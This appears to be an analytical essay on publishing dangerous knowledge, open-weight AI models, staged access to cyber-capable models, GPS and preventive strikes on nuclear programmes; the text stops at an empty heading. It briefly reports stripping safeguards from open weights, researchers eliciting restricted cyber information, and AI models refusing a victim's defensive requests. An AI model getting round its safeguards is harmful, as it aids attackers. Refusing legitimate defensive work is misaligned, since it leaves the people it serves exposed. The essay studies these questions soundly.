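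In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. Officials looked for a way to give the complete papers only to scientists who needed them, but could not set one up in time.

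In March the board considered revised versions. Fouchier had made it clearer that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The board now voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

Supporters of publication said that health laboratories could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that the papers would help a terrorist, or encourage more laboratories to make viruses that might escape. No known attack or leak has resulted from the papers. There has been no H5N1 pandemic either, so the benefit of early warning has not had its main test. But in 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a list of genetic changes for laboratories to look out for, so defenders made some use of research like this.

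### When does publishing help the defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide such cases. The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is whether it helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned it anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves.

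For defenders, it matters whether a fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it. The table applies these two questions to some of the examples.

| Published knowledge | Fix | Getting it to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often within weeks | Often automatic |
| A flaw in master-key locks | Replace the system | Slow and expensive, one building at a time |
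| How to make a new virus | Perhaps a vaccine, but HIV still has none | Slow, even if a vaccine exists |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | Not applicable |

In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a method for using one ordinary key to work out the master key that opens every door in a building. Computer security researchers routinely publish flaws, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because locks can't be patched remotely. Publishing a centrifuge design would favor attackers even more, since knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help a defender build a better bunker.

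Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research often resembles the locks. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and trick a company into sending them money. This works because people recognise one another by voice, which they can't easily stop doing. Software that detects AI output can help, but attackers can adapt to it. Grover's developers, whose AI model wrote fake news articles, found that the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards.

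Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, because everyone in a field could use it to excuse the same harm. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research helps security less than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion concerns only deliberate misuse, not the wider benefits of open science. Since 2020, AI has become good at finding software flaws, which are relatively easy to fix, so the same model may help defenders in computer security but attackers in fraud or biology.

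### Which kinds of openness does Bostrom favour?

Misuse is only part of the problem, because publication also affects the race. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expects almost any increase in openness to be beneficial in the near term because it spreads useful technology. His view of the long term depends on what developers share:

| Shared | Bostrom's long-term view |
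|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, unless they reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because rivals may trust one another more |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since society can plan ahead but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Probably harmful near the end of a race, less so while advanced AI is far off |

His main worry about science and code is that they bring competitors closer together. Suppose a developer has a finished AI but needs another six months to make it controllable. If many others have nearly the same system, at least one will probably go ahead without the safety work. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one.

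Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But Bostrom notes that if everyone has the same algorithms, success depends more on compute, so influence over AI would more closely follow existing wealth and political power. If compute is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could instead let a small team win by adding that idea to everyone else's published work.

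He also does not think that having many AI systems would necessarily keep each one in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together.

A developer might hope to publish freely now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks this could avoid much of the harm but would give up one of the main benefits of openness, because rivals would have little reason to relax if they knew the developer could stop sharing just when AI became most valuable.

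### What if anyone could build an atomic bomb?

Bostrom considers an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Building a nuclear weapon is difficult because it requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release the same energy with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

If anyone could make a city-destroying explosive from glass, metal and batteries, deterrence would not be enough. Even if only one person in a million were willing to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Banning those materials would be hopeless, and publishing the method would not help defenders stop the explosions. Bostrom does not claim that this kind of technology exists, but he hypothesises that if invention continues, someone will probably discover something that devastates civilisation unless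 governments become much better at preventing individual crimes and cooperating.

One possible remedy he discusses is constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing devices that send video and sound to monitoring centres, so that officials could intervene before a crime. A global authority would have to make sure no country opted out.

Universal surveillance and world government could themselves cause a catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone could find its opponents before they organised, and a world government would leave them no country to flee to. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and treats his thought experiment about cheap weapons of mass destruction as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against others. It would be a strong reason if those weapons already existed. While they are only a possibility, it seems better to control the scarce ingredients of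 particular dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and the largest AI models need a great deal of compute to train, so governments can monitor both without watching everyone. Monitoring AI becomes harder once a developer has published a model's weights, since running the model takes far less compute than training it.

### How have people misused open-weight models?

The clearest large-scale harm involves images and video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024. Offenders appeared to have further trained freely available models on illegal material. Developers could not cut them off because the models ran on the offenders' own machines.

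Hackers use open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model, hosted on Hugging Face, to generate commands, which the malware then ran on victims' computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. But the commands were simple enough for a competent hacker to write, so the model probably added little. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet-accessible computers running open-weight models in 130 countries. The companies could read the models' standing instructions on about a quarter of these computers, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harm.

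People also misuse closed models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This was a more advanced use of AI than the one in Ukraine. But Anthropic could examine what the attackers had asked for, close their accounts and warn the victims. It could have done none of this if the attackers had been running a downloaded model privately.

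There seems to be no public evidence that an open-weight model has contributed to a biological attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but the best open-weight models of 2025 are a poor guide to the risks from those of 2027.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of building it. A developer that publishes weights should therefore assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and consider what the model could do without them.

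Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the models.

The test was sensible, but its comparison with existing models is open to Shevlane and Dafoe's objection. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed limit on a stripped model's capabilities would avoid this, though one developer's limit wouldn't stop others from releasing more capable models.

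Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much longer than models with ordinary safeguards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that learns to repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software.

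### Who benefits from open weights?

Open-weight models let a hospital or bank use AI without sending private data to another company. Outside researchers can also look inside these models and test new safety methods on them, which they can rarely do with closed ones.

Defenders may not need the weights of the most capable models. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, and a typical task cost about $152. The teams agreed to publish their systems, which gave defenders free tools, but the systems relied heavily on closed commercial models that defenders still had to pay for.

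The evidence from poorer countries is similarly mixed. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts open-weight models from Alibaba and Google to Southeast Asian languages that large developers often neglect. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot as well as open weights, two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Yet one of the best studies of AI in African health care used a closed model. In almost 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The clinics could use the assistant without having the weights, but they depended on a foreign company to keep offering the service at an affordable price.

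### Should developers release the weights of their best models?

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking skills. If defenders can use the closed models during that time, they can repair many software flaws before attackers can run equally capable models privately. Hospitals and small companies that install updates late would still be exposed. In biology, the delay is probably too short to develop and distribute defences. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

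The argument that open weights prevent domination is weaker than it looks. A model several months old may be a useful check on a powerful company or government while AI improves gradually, but useless if progress speeds up enough to make a short lead decisive. People who download the weights would have far less compute than the developer, so they could run fewer copies of the model. Publishing the weights also narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals.

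The case for releasing a model's weights is therefore good when the model without its safeguards would add little to what attackers can do, or when defenders can quickly fix the weaknesses it exposes. It is poor when the model could help someone with moderate skills make a dangerous virus. A developer that is unsure can wait, since it can publish the weights later but can't take them back.

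## Can a leader share the benefits and keep the control?

The owner of a technology can let outsiders use it without publishing it or handing it over, as AI developers do when they sell access to a model but keep its weights private.

A leader that wants to share the benefits of a technology and keep control of it needs users to trust that it won't cut them off, or they will look for a substitute. It must also be able to detect misuse and stop it, or it will have little more control than if it had given the technology away. These requirements conflict because the ability to cut off criminals also allows the leader to cut off allies.

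### GPS and its rivals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast time signals. A receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free once it was working.

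GPS receivers do not transmit, so the Pentagon could not see who was using the system or exclude a single enemy. Instead, under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the civilian signal that limited its accuracy to about 100 metres for everyone. American and allied forces used a separate, encrypted signal.

The US policy of adding errors to the civilian GPS signal worked badly. The US military ran short of its own receivers in the 1991 Gulf War and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon had to switch the errors off. The US Coast Guard later broadcast corrections that let ships cancel most of the error. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres. His administration said it could now deny the signal in a single region if national security required it.

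Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, anyway. European governments approved the main funding in March 2002, almost two years after the civilian signal improved, so poor accuracy can't have been the main reason. Fear of dependence is a better explanation. President Jacques Chirac of France had warned a few months earlier that Europe would become a vassal without Galileo, and the regional switch-off was what he feared. But the European Commission also expected Galileo to create jobs and a large market for European firms, and it is hard to say whether governments would have funded the satellites out of fear of dependence alone.

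China's motives are harder to establish. Chinese accounts describe two humiliations. In 1993 the freighter *Yinhe*, which American officials suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, supposedly lost its GPS signal at sea. In 1996 the Chinese army supposedly lost track of missiles it had fired near Taiwan. There seems to be no public proof that the United States interfered in either case. Chinese engineers had proposed a national system in 1983, and the government approved BeiDou in 1994, so the missile story can at most explain why China later sped up its work. Russia's GLONASS began as a Soviet military project and launched its first satellite in 1982, before Reagan's promise.

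### Symphonie and Ariane

In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to launch the satellites on Europa, a European rocket, but Europa kept failing and its sponsors gave up on it in 1973, so the two governments had to ask the United States for a launch. Washington agreed on condition that the satellites remained experimental, which stopped them from competing commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation in which the United States had the largest share. American rockets launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975.

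The American condition strengthened a case for Europe's Ariane rocket that already had powerful supporters, though people often describe it as the reason Ariane exists. It helped the French argue that a country without a launcher needs its competitor's permission to do business. But ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, more than a year before the first Symphonie launch, so they acted on the terms they expected rather than on experience. France had already put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket in 1965, and Europe had been working on the Europa rocket since the early 1960s. Ariane was also part of a bargain in which France paid most of the rocket's cost, West Germany got a laboratory for the American space shuttle, and Britain got a maritime satellite.

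Britain had reacted similarly when American law cut it off from nuclear weapons research in 1946. In all these cases the countries that built substitutes had money, engineers and usually an earlier plan. Countries without them presumably also resented their dependence but had to accept it.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

Staged access means giving a capability first, or only, to selected users while the developer keeps the technology. Anthropic used it in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their software before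 attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic chose the participants, but the US government soon had a say. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the NSA had access, and in late April the White House opposed a plan to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more users without slowing the service for the government. The article also reports that a few unauthorised people gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, so limiting access to a small group did not guarantee control.

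Foreigners were also asking for access. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reports that the president of Germany's central bank wanted every financial institution to have it. By 12 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without success, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile offered its own cyber model to European authorities and businesses. Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person, but Quartz (2026) reports that the company said it needed clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access.

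On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. They included Japan's government, which had been seeking access, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* lists Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the others.

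### The cut-off in June

Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

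Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had got one of the models to give restricted information about cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials. Anthropic replied that, in the demonstration it had seen, the model found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

Access was restored unevenly. Some early users, such as Cisco, had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). In late June the government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, but that day the Commission said ENISA still had not received the access it was promised (MLex,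 *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

Unlike the operators of GPS, an AI developer can monitor each customer's use and close individual accounts. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for attempts to bypass its safeguards. This ability to target individual customers should make crude measures like Selective Availability unnecessary, but the June order was even cruder because it excluded people by nationality rather than conduct.

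### What the defenders achieved

Large companies that owned their code made good use of the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and there the repairs went slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in such software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

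| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. If all 629 patches came in the 30 weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers patched about 21 flaws a week, and the other 4,458 reports would take about four years at that rate. This estimate is probably too long, since Anthropic's count misses some patches and some reports are false alarms or trivial. But several maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

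Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers rating the same flaws put 51.3 per cent in those categories. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that Anthropic's headline count of patches was about twice the count in its detailed ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that the company asked people to trust claims they couldn't check. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that doesn't explain why its patch totals disagree.

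### How long did the head start last?

By one measure, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking ability lasted less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives results for the British government's 32-step simulated cyberattack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, succeeded in 2 of 10. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5, so Anthropic may have kept more of its lead than the early results suggested.

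Anthropic itself gave a longer estimate in June, when its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. This estimate is a better measure of the time defenders have, because an attacker who uses GPT-5.5 still has to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring.

### The restricted release of Astra

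In September, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but withheld the model's strongest cyber functions. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

OpenAI offered three levels of access to Astra. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Approved customers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use Astra for common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Only a small group of testers got full access. OpenAI selected these testers and said that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers included any foreign government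 or company, and there seems to be no public record of who asked for access and was refused.

OpenAI had described its vetting in August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It checks users' identities, makes them attest to lawful use, limits what they may do and monitors them. In OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 per cent for users at the lower Daybreak level, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for the higher level, answered 95 per cent.

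Less is known about what defenders achieved with Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers, but the company has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's count. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber skills, as they have recently, they will match Astra between January and April 2027.

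Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models for help, but they refused its requests. Forlini reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Why middle powers want their own AI

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth and technical skill but without the resources of the United States or China. Their dependence on foreign technology was well known before the cut-off in June. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites estimates that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. When the cut-off made the risk concrete, a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had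 suddenly lost Fable 5, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that someone else can unplug.

A government has roughly four options, and it can combine them:

| Option | Main benefit | Who could still cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to foreign models | The best models immediately | The developer or its government |
| Host a foreign developer's data centres | Nearby compute under local law | The same, since the developer keeps the weights |
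| Pool money and compute with other countries | A larger project than one country can afford | Its partners and the chip suppliers |
| Build a national model | Weights that it owns | The chip suppliers |

If a country holds a model's weights, nobody can delete the model remotely. But American companies design most advanced AI chips, so a country that builds its own models may end up depending on foreign chips instead of foreign models. A chip embargo would at least take effect slowly, because existing chips would keep working for years.

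Nolan describes an EU package of June 2026 that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and would triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, would prefer smaller, more efficient models and alliances with similar countries, since closing a gap of a few percentage points may not justify the cost of an all-out race. Her argument is reasonable for most office work but less reassuring for cyber defence, where one flaw that only the attacker's model can find may be enough for an attack to succeed.

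*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) suggests that middle powers can also gain influence without a frontier model. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's AI, so countries such as Singapore, India and South Korea can put off choosing a side, cooperate selectively with both and help set standards that both accept. This might give them a say in the rules, but influence over standards would not have restored anyone's access to Mythos 5 in June.

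### South Korea's choice

South Korea has used most of these options at once, including hosting and buying. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Group to develop data centres there. Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were in the June expansion of Glasswing. Nvidia also agreed in 2025 to supply South Korea with about 260,000 AI chips, around 50,000 for the government and the rest for large companies.

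South Korea is also building national AI models. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to develop them and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

That decision is debatable. Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded, so using the component did not expose the model to a sudden cut-off. But Alibaba could stop publishing new versions, and engineers who rely on them may not learn to build the component themselves. The decision makes sense if South Korea mainly wants the skills. If it mainly wants protection against a repeat of what happened in June, a free open-weight model that is a few months old already provides much of that, and a national model has to be better than the free one to justify its cost.

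South Korea has unusual bargaining power as well. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which American AI chips need. A country with nothing comparable to withhold would have more reason to pool its efforts with others.

### Does the head start make people safer?

AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but patching them still depends largely on people. Mozilla could use its head start because it has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself. An open-source maintainer with a long list of reports gained much less. More money for maintainers would probably improve safety more than a slightly longer head start.

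Critics object that when access is restricted, the developer or its government decides who is protected. This matters less for shared software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that Anthropic did not give access to Mythos. The objection is much stronger for software that only one organisation runs. A European bank that runs its own decades-old programs gains little from an American bank's access to Mythos, and may become the easier target.

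Giving everyone access would not have solved this, because attackers would have got the model too. OpenAI compromised in April. According to The Next Web, it offered a weaker cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders, while Anthropic gave a stronger one to about 50 organisations. Anthropic moved in the same direction on 6 October, when it opened a three-level access programme to qualifying security professionals.

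Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would rule out staged access unless the law let companies refuse buyers who fail a security check. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. By publishing its criteria and hearing appeals, that body could make the choice of defenders fairer. But it could not guarantee foreigners continued access while the models belong to American companies, because the US government could overrule it as it overruled Anthropic in June.

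## Will rivals attack to stop someone from winning?

When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, their governments could only complain or look for substitutes. A country that expects to lose a far more important contest can also attack while it is still strong enough. An attack is preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and preemptive if it is meant to head off an imminent attack.

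### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that each would prefer to fighting. Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a commitment problem can lead rivals to fight anyway, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

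A simplified version has two states that divide a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it can expect a share p1 of the pie in both periods. If it waits and fights in the second period, it can expect only p2. War costs it d in every period from then on, so its choices are worth:

Attack now = 2(p1 − d)

Wait = 1 + (p2 − d)

The 1 is the whole of the first pie, the most that the rising state can offer for peace today. In the second period the rising state will concede only p2 − d, because its rival could get no more than that by fighting. Even if it receives the whole pie today, the declining state attacks when:

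2p1 − p2 − d > 1

With p1 at 0.8 and d at 0.1, the decision depends on how far the declining state expects to fall:

| Later share from war (p2) | Attack now | Wait | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Wait |

When p2 is 0.3, both states would do better than in a war if the declining state received 0.75 of the pie in each period. The declining state would get 1.5 in total instead of 1.4, and the rising state would get 0.5 instead of at most 0.4. But in the second period the rising state could hand over only 0.2 without provoking a war, and the declining state knows this.

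Powell's own model continues indefinitely, and war destroys a fraction d of what the winner takes. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. A fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth, but no fall is large enough if war destroys half. A state should therefore be much more willing to bomb a few buildings in a country that can't hit back than to risk a nuclear war.

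Some plans for winning the AI race depend on a promise of this kind. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States, once it is clearly going to win, should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, in the hope of preventing a last-ditch attack. But by then the United States would be close to being strong enough to break the promise, so China would have little reason to rely on it. Rendall and colleagues mention the idea that advanced AI could itself help countries make binding commitments. That would solve the problem only if the method worked, and both sides trusted it, before one of them pulled ahead.

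### Why Washington did not strike Moscow or Beijing

Some Americans wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Talk of preventive war continued after the Soviet test of 1949. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace. The White House disowned the remark, and by early 1955 President Eisenhower's administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

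The American share from a war (p1) was lower than the nuclear monopoly suggests, which weakened the case for attack. The few dozen bombs of 1948 could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Washington also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one the following month.

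China was weaker, and the United States came closer to attacking it. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, President Kennedy seriously considered force, and his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 an American envoy raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action against it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than strike without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

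Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the military toll of an attack. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In the example, p2 would then be only slightly below p1, which gives little reason to fight.

A working arsenal doesn't remove the danger of attack altogether. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites, even though China had tested its first bomb five years earlier.

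### What the raid on Osirak achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Iranian aircraft had hit it the previous September but done little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but seems to have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

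Defenders of the raid can point out that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, which Braut-Hegghammer accepts, and that Iraq never got a bomb. Without the raid, Saddam might still have started a weapons programme later, using the experience his engineers had gained at Osirak. But Israel could not have counted on a much larger war ten years later to stop the weapons effort that its raid had set off.

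Syria offers better support for striking early. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor there before it began operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Braut-Hegghammer suggests an explanation in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, especially if it can't find another supplier. A country that already makes its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, has more invested and may conclude that only a nuclear weapon will prevent another attack. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to establish much more.

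### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do this if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries had opposed foreign policies. Fox and colleagues recomputed the estimate for violent conflict from the same data and got the same number.

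Most strikes on nuclear programs happened during wars that were already under way, including the Iran-Iraq War, the 1991 Gulf War and World War II, when the Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway. Other states considered an attack but did not carry one out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967, and Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

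Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. This seems to conflict with cases in Fuhrmann's survey, in which India held back partly for fear of condemnation and the United States partly because of the military consequences. Those cases may be exceptions to the statistical pattern, but we can infer little from the finding about China and the United States, because the data leave out targets that already had nuclear weapons.

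*Unfair fights* argues that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts much stronger. The two-period example gives the same result. If the two states start equal (p1 = 0.5), the declining state never attacks, however far it expects to fall. But in Powell's longer model, patient states can fight even from an equal start, because the losses from waiting continue forever.

### The strikes on Iran

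In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days. Iran already enriched its own uranium, so it is among the states where Braut-Hegghammer thought a strike might speed up efforts to get a bomb.

Nobody outside Iran can say whether the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear programme worked. President Trump declared the programme "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and a Pentagon spokesman soon afterwards said one to two years. Before the attacks, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It now can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. On 12 June 2025,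 Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the attacks prevented the visit and that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. It adds that missing information is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything to weapons.

A larger war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. The war's intense phase wound down in April without an agreement. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, and that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month. On 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear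 sites*. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

The strikes must have destroyed equipment that will take time to replace. But they did not settle the dispute, since a second war followed within nine months, and they deprived the outside world of its best source of information about what remains.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

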